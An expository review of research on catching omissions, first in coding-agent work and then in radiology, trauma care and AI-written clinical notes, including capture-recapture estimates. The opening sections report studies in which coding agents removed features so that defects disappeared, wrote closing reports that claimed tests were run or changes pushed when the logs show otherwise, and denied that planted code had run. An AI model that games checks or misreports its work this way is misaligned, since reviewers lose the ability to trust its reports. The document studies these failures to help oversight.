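Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, measured how much the tests miss. They selected 34 programming tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the original developer's fix, and had four models attempt each one. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests. When the researchers also checked that a particular piece of old code was gone, only 57 (41.9%) passed both the tests and the check.

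Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 29 attempts that failed the new check may have been valid solutions that didn't require the deletion. They therefore built a second test of 200 tasks that consisted only of deleting code. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79.0%, and the weakest on 18.0%. In 69.8% of failures across all the models, the model left in place some of the code it was supposed to delete.

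Telling the models to delete the code and not work around it changed their success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Giving them the exact lines to remove raised it by 6.5 to 31.5 points. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the tasks, now mostly because it deleted too much or added code. The models evidently recognized that they had to delete something, but often failed to identify where the deletion should end.

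Agents can also delete things they should keep. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested coding agents that were told to fix any problems a proposed change had introduced. Some removed the new feature altogether. This also removed the defect, so a reviewer who looked only for the defect would have considered the problem solved. The researchers then gave the agents feedback from an external checker, with and without a check for removed features.

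| Runs in which the agent removed the feature | Fable | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent working alone | 44 | 31 | 13 |
| Checker without the check for removed features | 17 | 29 | 19 |
| Checker with the check for removed features | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Fable's 44 removals came from 125 runs. The checker's other feedback helped Fable but made little difference to Sonnet, and Haiku removed more features with it than without it. The specific check reduced removals in all three models. The agent still had to respond to the check, and in six of the nine runs that ended without the feature, the checker had reported the removal.

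### What agents leave out of their reports

Many people review an agent's work by reading its closing report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these reports with the logs of real coding sessions and found that the average report referred to about one action in eleven. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Most of what the reports left out probably didn't matter, since few people would want a list of every file the agent opened.

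It is more serious when an agent reports a step it never took. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, but its log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no push command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't say how common these claims were. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, but its verdicts matched hand coding only 56% of the time and were too lenient towards the agents, so the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

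A report may also make a skipped step look complete because the agent had planned it. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had announced. The further their actions departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the actions (Spearman correlation 0.55). The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading files and running commands, so it shows a general tendency but can't identify particular false claims.

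An agent may have a good reason to abandon its plan, such as learning that a step is unnecessary. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later when the agent had departed from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). A reviewer should therefore take the list of required steps from the instructions, not from the agent's plan.

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader could learn from different records of the same work. They wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened in 37 coding tasks and had a language model answer them from each record.

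| Source of the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked directly | 93.6% |

The researchers drew the questions from the full record, which gives that record an advantage. But the gap was still about 36 percentage points for questions that two AI models had both judged relevant to a supervisor. In one task, the agent found that changing a password could cause a server error for some users instead of logging them out as it should, but its reports didn't convey this.

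The gap also remained when the repairs succeeded. For 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, readers answered 57.1% of the questions from the reports and 91.9% from the full record.

Most of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned too vaguely. Two people examined a sample, and one attributed 55% of the gap to this vagueness, the other 59%. A report that mentions "some testing" may satisfy a reader without identifying which tests the agent ran. Adding evidence from the record made a detectable difference, but adding a brief mention of a missing subject did not.

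The agents' success with direct questions suggests that a reviewer should ask directly about each required step, for example, "Which command did you use to test the new database, and what was the result?" The reviewer still needs to check the agent's answers against the log, because Xu and colleagues asked about events that had happened, not steps the agents had skipped.

General requests for a complete report may not help much. *Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing* (2026) tested whether models would include a numerical qualification of a result in a manuscript. Sonnet left it out in all 30 sessions under the original instructions, and did so again when told to be accurate and complete. When a rule named the kind of information to include, Sonnet added it in 25 of 30 sessions. The specific rule had 23 words and the general one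 had four, so length may also have contributed.

Newer models appear to be much more honest about unfinished work. Digital Applied (2026) reports a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which models summarised a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. These rates don't measure every omission, because an honest summary can still leave out something the reader needs.

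Reports can also be wrong about things an agent did unknowingly. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers planted a file that software could load in place of a genuine module, and the agents unknowingly ran its hidden code in 62 trials. Only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem. Three of those 13 denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

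### Comparing the log, the final state and the report

Each kind of evidence answers a different question about a required step:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | Which recorded actions the agent took, and in what order | Actions recorded elsewhere, or whether the agent drew the right conclusion |
| Final state | Whether a lasting result exists, such as a backup file | Whether the agent asked permission, ran a test or kept to the required order |
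| Agent's report | What the agent claims, and any reason it gives for skipping a step | Whether the claims are true and complete |

The final state is most useful for checking steps that leave something behind. A backup file that opens correctly is better evidence than a log entry for a backup command, because the command may have failed. But reviewers can't tell from the final state whether an agent ran a test that left no file, and even when there is a file, its origin can be ambiguous. In the experiment with the planted file, the hidden code would write to a particular location if it ran. In one trial it never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report in that location. The researchers needed independent logs to determine that the agent, not the hidden code, had written the file.

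A log is the best evidence that a step never happened, but only if it is complete. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, found that the software may record scheduled jobs in separate files, and that agents can hand work to subagents that have their own transcripts. If a subagent made a database backup, the main log might contain only the request. The reviewer has to collect all the relevant logs before concluding that the agent skipped the step.

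A log that contains every required step doesn't prove that the agent acted sensibly. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on 15 multi-stage data analysis cases, found that an agent could run the required analysis, get the correct values and still take the wrong next step. In the migration, the agent might run the test, learn that 200 records are missing and notify the staff anyway. Its log would still match all five required steps, giving it a fitness of 1. To catch this, the process model would also need a rule that if the test finds missing records, the agent must fix the problem before it notifies anyone.

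## Adding a second reviewer or an AI assistant

A second reviewer usually helps catch omissions such as a skipped backup or a missing allergy. The benefit is smaller than multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates would suggest, because two people tend to miss the same things. An AI assistant may notice things that people miss, but its users may also overlook whatever it leaves unmarked.

### What a second reviewer adds

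The reviewer in the earlier example catches 60% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. Suppose an equally good colleague checks the same notes, and the clinic follows up every note that either of them flags. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the notes with omissions, so together they catch 84%.

Two reviewers also raise more false alarms than one. Both will pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the sound notes, so the pair wrongly flags 36%. If 18 of 100 notes are flawed, the second reviewer would catch about four more omissions and raise about 13 more false alarms.

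Two reviewers who work separately can still miss the same omissions, because some are harder to find than others. Suppose half the omissions are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the obvious ones and 51% of the subtle ones, or 75% overall. If each reviewer instead had a 60% chance of catching any given omission, together they would catch 84%.

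A second reviewer adds nothing if both reviewers miss the same omissions. Two doctors who read an AI-written note without opening the transcript come close to this, since neither can see that the note left out an allergy the patient mentioned. Asking one AI judge the same question eight times has a similar weakness, and it helped only a little in Fox and colleagues' tests.

### Double reading in radiology

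Radiologists call this arrangement *double reading*. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviews 46 studies of it, excluding those that dealt only with screening. In one of the 46, Wormanns and colleagues had radiologists look for 457 lung nodules in CT scans of nine patients.

| Nodules found | One reader | Two readers | Three readers |
|---|---|---|---|
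| Observed | 64% | 79% | 87% |
| Expected if misses were unrelated | 64% | 87% | 95% |

The second reader found about 42% of the nodules that the first had missed. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, the second would have found 64%. It took three readers to reach the figure that this assumption predicts for two.

The shortfall is larger in breast screening. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, single readers detected 63.9% of cancers on average, and double reading with a consensus discussion raised this to 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, double reading would have detected 87%. Readers dismissed a correct suspicion in discussion only once, so the discussions can't explain the gap. Part of the gap must arise because the total includes cancers that came to light between screening rounds, some of which nobody could have seen on the earlier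 image.

The choice of second reader also matters. Two of the eight radiologists in that study, both breast specialists, found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. In *Why we still miss breast cancers*, Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the first reader didn't report a faint patch near the edge of a mammogram, probably because of its position. The second reader reported it, and a biopsy found invasive cancer.

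Adding a second reader can also lead to more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, another large screening study, covers 99,013 mammograms that two people read without seeing each other's results. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. About 13% of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls.

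A computer can help a reader more than a second person can if it misses different things from the reader. Geijer and Geijer describe a study by Rubin and colleagues in which single readers found 50% of lung nodules, two readers found 63%, and one reader with a detection program found 76% to 85%. The program had helped to establish which nodules were real, so the comparison favours it somewhat. Wormanns and colleagues found a similar pattern (54%, 67% and 79%), but the program also raised more false alarms than the radiologists.

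In the studies that Geijer and Geijer reviewed, the second reader disagreed with the first in 0.4% to 22% of cases. The lowest figure comes from emergency head scans and one of the highest from children's scans that a specialist reviewed. A disagreement doesn't prove that the first reader was wrong, but two studies compared both readings with the final diagnosis, and the specialist's second reading was more accurate in 84% of cases in one and 90% in the other. Geijer and Geijer suggest reserving systematic double reading for high-risk types of examination, because reading everything twice takes many working hours.

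### Checks that can reveal different errors

Radiotherapy clinics use a series of different checks instead of repeating the same one. In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) worked out which of 15 common checks could have detected each of 292 incidents with the potential for serious harm and 30 less serious ones. A physicist's review of the treatment plan could have detected 63%, and no other single check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more did not help.

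The best combination included a separate review by a physician, a pause before treatment so the therapists could confirm the details, and a measurement of the radiation delivered. A measurement can reveal a wrong dose even if everyone who read the plan missed it.

These percentages are the share of errors that the checks could have detected, although later papers, including Nealon and colleagues' checklist trial, cite them as the share that the checks did detect. The incidents also came from voluntary reports, which leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the true maximum is probably below 97%.

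Physicists and doctors catch less in practice. According to *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy*, Gopan and colleagues found that physicists' plan reviews caught only 38% of the errors they could have caught. Nealon and colleagues cite a figure of 67% from Gopan's work, and neither paper explains the difference. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds* (2020), Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly slipped plans with simulated errors into the weekly meetings where radiation oncologists review one another's cases. The oncologists caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems.

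### Examining an injured patient again

Trauma teams, like radiologists, can miss a second abnormality. When a patient arrives unconscious after a car crash, the team concentrates on the bleeding that could kill them and can easily miss a broken finger or a torn knee ligament. Many hospitals therefore use a *tertiary survey*, in which staff repeat the complete examination within 24 hours of admission and review all the scans and blood tests again. They repeat the survey when the patient is awake and can say what hurts.

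*The effect of tertiary surveys on missed injuries in trauma* (Keijzers, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2012) reviewed ten studies. Overall, the surveys revealed new injuries in 4.3% of patients. The figure ranged from 1.3% in a large study to 65% in a small one, where one trauma surgeon who knew the study's purpose did all the surveys. In most of the studies that reported how many patients with missed injuries needed surgery for them, the figure was between 10% and 30%.

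A hospital that introduces the survey may seem to miss more injuries, because most studies count every injury the survey finds as missed. The better measure is what the team still misses after the survey, which only one study in the review reported. In that study, the share of patients with such injuries fell from 2.4% (81 of 3,412) to 1.5% (52 of 3,442) after the hospital adopted a formal survey. None of the ten studies was randomised, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the fall.

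A later study shows that a repeat examination can fail simply because staff don't do it. *A Prospective Evaluation of Missed Injuries in Trauma Patients* (Keijzers, Campbell and colleagues, 2013) covered 487 patients treated before or after an Australian hospital introduced a form for the examination, staff training and an instruction from the head of surgery. The share of patients who were re-examined rose only from 27% to 42%, and missed injuries did not fall.

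Once the form was in use, staff in that hospital found overlooked injuries in 9.4% of the patients they surveyed and 1.4% of the others, though they may have surveyed the patients they were already worried about. About one in six of the patients the researchers could follow up had an injury that was found only after they went home. Most were bruises and similar injuries, but five patients needed surgery.

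The tertiary survey may find fewer missed injuries when patients have had modern scans. *Tertiary Survey in the Days of Modern Imaging* reports only six clinically significant missed injuries among 507 patients, more than half of whom had no significant injury. Three of the six were broken teeth, and only one was in an area that the hospital's whole-body CT scan was meant to cover.

A bone scan can find injuries that the usual diagnosis and the tertiary survey miss. *Scintigraphy for the diagnosis of primary unrecognised fractures in multiple trauma patients* describes 26 seriously injured patients who had a bone scan about a week after their accidents, when both were complete. The scan revealed 60 more bone injuries, 25 of which made no difference to treatment. It found 98.8% of the injuries on the final list, compared with 75.4% for the usual procedure, but the researchers used the scan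 to draw up that list.

For an AI-written note, the equivalent would be rereading the whole transcript after correcting the urgent mistakes, ideally with a different method from the first check.

### How an assistant's marks can cause omissions

An AI assistant that marks suspicious places changes how its user searches. Suppose it draws a box around a nodule in the right lung but doesn't mark a broken rib on the left. The radiologist may go straight to the box, confirm the nodule and search the rest of the image less carefully. Or they may notice the rib but decide it is probably nothing because it has no box. Both are forms of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

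*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) provided early evidence of this. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms using a program that marked possible cancers. Half the sets showed cancer, and the researchers deliberately chose many cancers that the program had missed. Another 19 readers later judged the same images without the program.

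| Correct decisions | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks at all | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Compared with readers without the program, readers with it did worst on cancers in images without any marks. Experienced readers later judged six of the 30 cancers to be practically invisible. Excluding those six, the rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the program and 54% without it.

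The readers with the program recalled fewer patients in every row of the table, so they may also have had a stricter decision threshold. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. But a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain those results, because 12 of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

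The readers knew the program from an earlier trial in which it had missed about a third of the cancers. This time it missed two thirds, and nobody told the readers. Some didn't notice, and five of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought the marks were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

An eye-tracking study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) supported the first explanation, that marks reduce searching elsewhere. People without medical training looked for targets in noisy images, and for some of them a simulated program marked most of the targets. In one of two experiments, people who saw marks missed unmarked targets more often than people who saw none. In both experiments, people who saw marks looked at a smaller share of the image.

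Some evidence supports the second explanation too. In an experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants more often mistook a cancer for a harmless mass when the program had put its mark in the wrong place. They had found the mass, so the misplaced mark must have influenced how they judged it. The same laboratory has seen this effect in only some of its experiments.

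### When the AI wrongly reports nothing

In newer experiments, radiologists see an explicit verdict that an image is normal. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists judge 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The first time, they had no AI. The other three times, they saw verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from AI systems. The researchers had written the verdicts themselves and made 12 of them wrong, including four "normal" verdicts for X-rays of patients with lung cancer.

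Without AI, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7% of their readings of those four cancers. When the AI wrongly called the cases "normal", this rose to 33.0% if the radiologists believed the AI's verdict would stay in the patient's file and 26.7% if they believed it wouldn't. The difference between 33.0% and 26.7% could easily be due to chance.

In the last session, the AI also drew boxes around suspicious areas, and the figure was 20.7%. The four cancers had no boxes because the AI had called those images normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, so the radiologists could give these four more attention. Practice could also explain the improvement, since this session always came last. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each percentage rests on 20 readings, but the rise from 2.7% is still too large to dismiss.

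Another study used a commercial AI product that made its own mistakes. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had pairs of radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists in each pair read separately, and any case that either had flagged was settled by discussion. Six weeks later, the pairs repeated the procedure with the AI's scores and marks on the screen.

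With the AI, the pairs detected 75% of the cancers, down from 81% without it. They missed 39 cancers that they had found unaided and found 16 that they had missed unaided. But they correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%, so they made more correct decisions overall (610 compared with 562). The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists moved towards that threshold.

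The second reader gave little protection here, perhaps because both readers saw the same AI output. After seeing it, one reader withdrew a suspicion in 66 cases, 25 of them in women who had cancer. The other did so in 102 cases, 32 of them in women who had cancer. They withdrew suspicions more often when the signs were subtle.

Experience reduces this kind of reliance but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Wrong ratings can be too high or too low, so these figures don't measure omissions alone.

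Marks don't always narrow the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. When a box correctly marked the lesion, the radiologists found it sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image overall and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which AI support reduced the area readers looked at while their accuracy improved.

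The gaze results don't cover the images where the AI missed the lesion, but the radiologists' answers do. Twelve lesions had no box, and the images showing them had no false boxes either.

| Unmarked lesions found, out of 12 | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Radiologist 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 5 | 7 |

The second radiologist agreed with the AI on almost 95% of images and was by far the fastest of the three. Averaging the three radiologists' results would have hidden the second's fall from eight to two, because the other two did slightly better with the boxes. There were too few lesions for those small gains to mean anything, but the fall suggests that an AI assistant could be safe for one reader and dangerous for another.

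All these experiments used images. Marks on an AI-written note could be worse in one respect, because they can only be placed on existing text and so can't point to a missing allergy.

### When a colleague's comment helps

Programmers reviewing a code change can usually see their colleagues' comments. An earlier comment might draw attention away from other problems, much as an AI's marks can. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or reminders*, tested this in an experiment with 85 developers, some of whom could see an existing comment about a bug.

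The comment made a difference only when it concerned a type of bug that reviewers don't normally think of. Developers who saw such a comment were more likely to find another bug of that type, and no less likely to find other types. Spadini and colleagues conclude that these comments act as reminders rather than distractions.

The result fits the earlier evidence on checklists, where naming an abnormality helped people find it. The next reviewer can learn what kind of omission to look for from a comment such as "this function doesn't check for an empty list", whereas a box on an X-ray mostly shows where to look. A colleague's comment also doesn't imply that the rest of the code is sound, but when a program is supposed to have searched the whole image, its marks imply that the unmarked areas are normal. The experiment did not test either explanation.

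### Who looks first, and who knows what

A reviewer can search first and see the AI's findings later, which prevents them from influencing the first search. But instructing reviewers to do this may not be enough. Alberdi and colleagues' readers were supposed to examine the films before looking at the program's marks, and made their final decision with the marks in front of them. They still missed more cancers than readers without the program. Software could hide the marks until the reader has recorded a first answer.

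Even then, the reader may withdraw a correct finding because the AI doesn't confirm it. A clinic could prevent this by letting the AI add findings but never remove them. If Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had counted every cancer that the radiologists recalled in either session, the total would have been 323 of 379, or 85%. But the radiologists would also have recalled at least a third of the healthy women. Some of the gain would come just from looking twice. In the trial that preceded Alberdi's study, readers changed their decision on a case 28% of the time between reading it with the program and reading it without.

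*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* tested the strictest version of this order, in which the AI analyzed each radiograph only after the radiologist had finished the report. The program disagreed with 5,289 of 25,104 reports. A radiologist working for the vendor checked the disagreements and found 47 clinically relevant omissions, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of them. The AI could not have caused any omissions in those reports, but a radiologist had to check about 150 disagreements for each confirmed omission. Nobody checked the reports where the AI agreed, so findings that both missed remain unknown.

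The same choice arises with a second human reader, who may or may not see what the first one found. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a study from a British lung cancer screening trial, four radiologists found an average of 77.5% of nodules on their own and 90.8% when they could see what trained radiographers had marked. False alarms rose from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan. Three radiologists improved a lot, and the fourth, who had found 89.2% alone, barely changed. The study shows that another person's marks can help, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists would have found more by searching first.

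Two studies in Geijer and Geijer's review compared the arrangements more directly. One, by Quekel and colleagues, tested how well readers detected lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays. Single readers found 33% of the cancers, two readers working together found 37%, and two working separately found 46%. The separate readers also raised more false alarms, on 13% of the healthy images instead of 8%.

Hessel and colleagues had eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays independently and then compared ways of combining their answers. The best method settled each disagreement with the vote of a third reader who didn't know what the dispute was about, which reduced errors by 37%. When two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their findings can also help to estimate what both missed.

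Adding a checklist or a second reader matters less when single readers already do well. Fultz and colleagues studied ovarian cancer scans and found a sensitivity of 93% to 94% for single readers, readers using a checklist, pairs who discussed the scans, and separate readings that were combined.

The costs in time differ more than the gains do:

| Arrangement | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Second reader works separately | A full second reading, or about 1,200 mammograms for each extra cancer in the study of 99,013 mammograms |
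| Two readers work together | Two people's time for one joint reading |
| Radiologist sees a radiographer's marks | The radiographer's full reading |
| AI output visible from the start | Mammograms took 13 seconds instead of 21, but chest X-rays with correct boxes took 4.9 seconds longer |
| AI checks the finished report | A person reviews each disagreement, about one report in five |

In the study where radiologists read mammograms faster, they also missed more cancers, so they may have saved some of that time by searching less. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also stopped timing when the radiologist made a decision, before the radiologist described any findings.

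Reviewers can also divide the work. For example, one can check medicines and allergies while the other checks symptoms and follow-up. This takes no more total time than one full review, but only one person checks each part. If each reviewer still catches 60% of the omissions in their half, the pair catches 60% overall. Dividing the work catches more omissions only if the smaller task makes each reviewer more thorough, or if each one knows their half better.

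None of the experiments above divided a single image or document in this way. The closest evidence is the radiotherapy analysis, where different checks covered different errors. But that study estimated what each check could detect and did not test people at work. Dividing the work also creates new gaps. If a patient says her sister reacted badly to an anaesthetic, the reviewer responsible for allergies may treat it as family history and the other reviewer may treat it as an allergy, so neither checks it.

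## Estimating how many omissions a review still misses

Even two careful reviewers will miss some omissions, and the notes they approve don't show how many. A clinic has to estimate the number, and the available methods tend to underestimate it, which makes the review look more thorough than it is.

### Planting an omission on purpose

Suppose a clinic wants to know how often its doctors notice that an AI-written note leaves out a patient's aspirin allergy. It can delete the allergy from complete notes and give them to doctors to review. Each deletion is a *planted omission*, and because the clinic knows what is missing, it can count how many the doctors catch. Deleting the entry from the allergy list may not be enough, because the treatment plan may still mention the allergy.

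Fox and colleagues therefore began by mapping every place where a clean note stated each fact. One model made the map, and a model from another developer corrected it for 23% of the facts. The notes repeated 52% of the critical details that a scribe could plausibly get wrong, compared with about a third of all facts.

To remove a fact completely, the researchers deleted every mention of it and, where necessary, fixed the punctuation or removed a clause that no longer made sense. Two models then checked that the fact was gone, that every deleted passage had stated it, that no other fact had disappeared with it, and that the note still read naturally. The models saw only the notes. When an earlier version of the check included the transcript, the model kept reporting that the fact was still there because it appeared in the transcript.

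These checks account for the 55 failures among the 126 attempts. The target fact was still present in 29 notes, 28 no longer read naturally, 18 had lost some other fact, and 15 had lost passages that didn't state the target fact. Some notes failed more than one check. The failures arose partly because some targets combined several facts, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical history. Fox and colleagues suggest choosing single facts in future.

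The researchers discarded failed deletions, so the remaining test notes overrepresent facts that are easy to delete, usually because the note mentioned them only once. An agent log would pose the same problem, since deleting the entry for a database backup doesn't hide the backup if a later entry lists the backup file.

Each note with a fact removed, such as an allergy, also needs a complete copy for comparison. Doctors who flag the flawed note may be objecting to something else, and if doctors also flag the complete copy, the missing allergy probably wasn't the reason. The rate at which they flag complete copies is also the false-alarm rate. Doctors would remember a note they had just read, so different doctors should read the two versions, or the same doctor should read them weeks apart.

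The twin has to be complete, which is hard to guarantee. Of the 98 reference notes that Fox and colleagues corrected, 17 still failed the strictest check, so a reviewer who flags one of those 17 notes may be right.

### Why rare omissions are easier to miss

A test in which half the notes have an omission will probably overstate how well human reviewers find omissions. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched displays for targets. Participants detected about 93% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and about 70% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

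The effect also occurs in hospitals. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammogram cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in daily work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for miss rates of up to 30% in radiology.

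How rare each kind of target is may matter more than how rare targets are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game about finding illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole gap.

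About 15% of the notes in the scribe census had an omission of some kind, but any particular kind, such as a missing drug allergy, must be rarer. A doctor who often finds that details about a patient's job are missing could still stop expecting a missing allergy.

The effect of rarity is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was adding occasional bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on participants' answers. It also raised the false-alarm rate, so at least some of the gain may have come from a lower threshold for reporting a target.

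An AI judge that reads each note separately can't learn from earlier notes that omissions are rare, so this effect presumably doesn't apply to it. Its test results may still not hold in practice for other reasons, as happened when Fox and colleagues moved from constructed notes to real ones.

To measure human reviewers fairly, a clinic could copy Evans and colleagues and plant a few omissions a month in ordinary work. It would have to restore each missing fact before anyone relied on the note. A precise estimate would take a long time because it needs many planted omissions. If doctors caught 30 of 50, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

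### What the flags mean in 1,000 notes

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have an omission. At the 24.6% detection rate it had on their benchmark, Fox and colleagues' full procedure would flag about 25 of those 100. With a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, it would also flag about 24 of the 900 complete notes. The table compares this with their single listing prompt, which had a detection rate of 36.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

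| | Notes flagged | Correct flags | Unflagged notes that still have an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | – | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Full procedure | 49 | 25 (50%) | 75 of 951 (7.9%) |
| Single listing prompt | 93 | 37 (40%) | 63 of 907 (7.0%) |

A note that passes either method is only slightly less likely to contain an omission than a note nobody reviewed, with a risk of 7.0% or 7.9% instead of 10%. For a doctor, the absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that the note is complete.

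The share of flags that are correct falls quickly as omissions become rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 notes had an omission, the full procedure would flag about 31 notes, and only 5 of those flags would be correct.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 3 flags on 112 clean notes. Fox and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.9% to 7.6%. In the example with 100 omissions, that means 8 to 68 false alarms, so the share of correct flags could range from about a quarter to three quarters. If the same procedure performed as it did on real scribe notes, it would flag about 253 of the 1,000 notes, and only a fifth of the flags would be correct.

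A clinic can estimate how many omissions a review missed from the number doctors confirm and the method's detection rate. Suppose doctors check all 49 flags and confirm 25 omissions. If the method catches 24.6% of all omissions, the total is about 25 / 0.246, or 102, which leaves 77 undetected. The 95% interval for the detection rate is 20.0% to 29.8%, so the number undetected could range from about 59 to 100.

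This calculation is only as accurate as the detection rate it uses. If a test overstates how many omissions a reviewer catches in daily work, the clinic will underestimate how many remain.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers' findings

When two reviewers work separately, their findings can be used to estimate how many omissions they both missed, even if their detection rates are unknown. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If the second batch includes half the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish.

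Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 omissions in a set of notes, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If that reviewer also found half of all the omissions, the 10 they found imply a total of 20. With small numbers this simple calculation can be biased, and it fails completely if the reviewers have no findings in common. Chapman's version corrects for both problems:

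total = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here a and b are the numbers of omissions each reviewer found, and m is the number both found. The example gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 3 remain. The standard error is also about 3, so the true number remaining could easily be zero or as high as 9.

Someone first has to remove the false alarms and decide which findings match. If one reviewer writes "no drug reactions listed" and the other writes "aspirin missing", counting these as two different omissions makes m too small and the estimate too high.

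### Why shared blind spots hide omissions

The formula assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find every omission. In the earlier example, half the omissions are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. With 40 omissions, each reviewer finds 24 on average, including 18 that both find. The formula gives 25 × 25 / 19 − 1, or about 32. Together the reviewers have found 30, so they would conclude that about 2 remain when the true number is 10.

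The reviewers often agree because both find the obvious omissions, and the more they agree, the fewer remaining omissions the formula estimates. Omissions that neither reviewer could notice don't affect the estimate.

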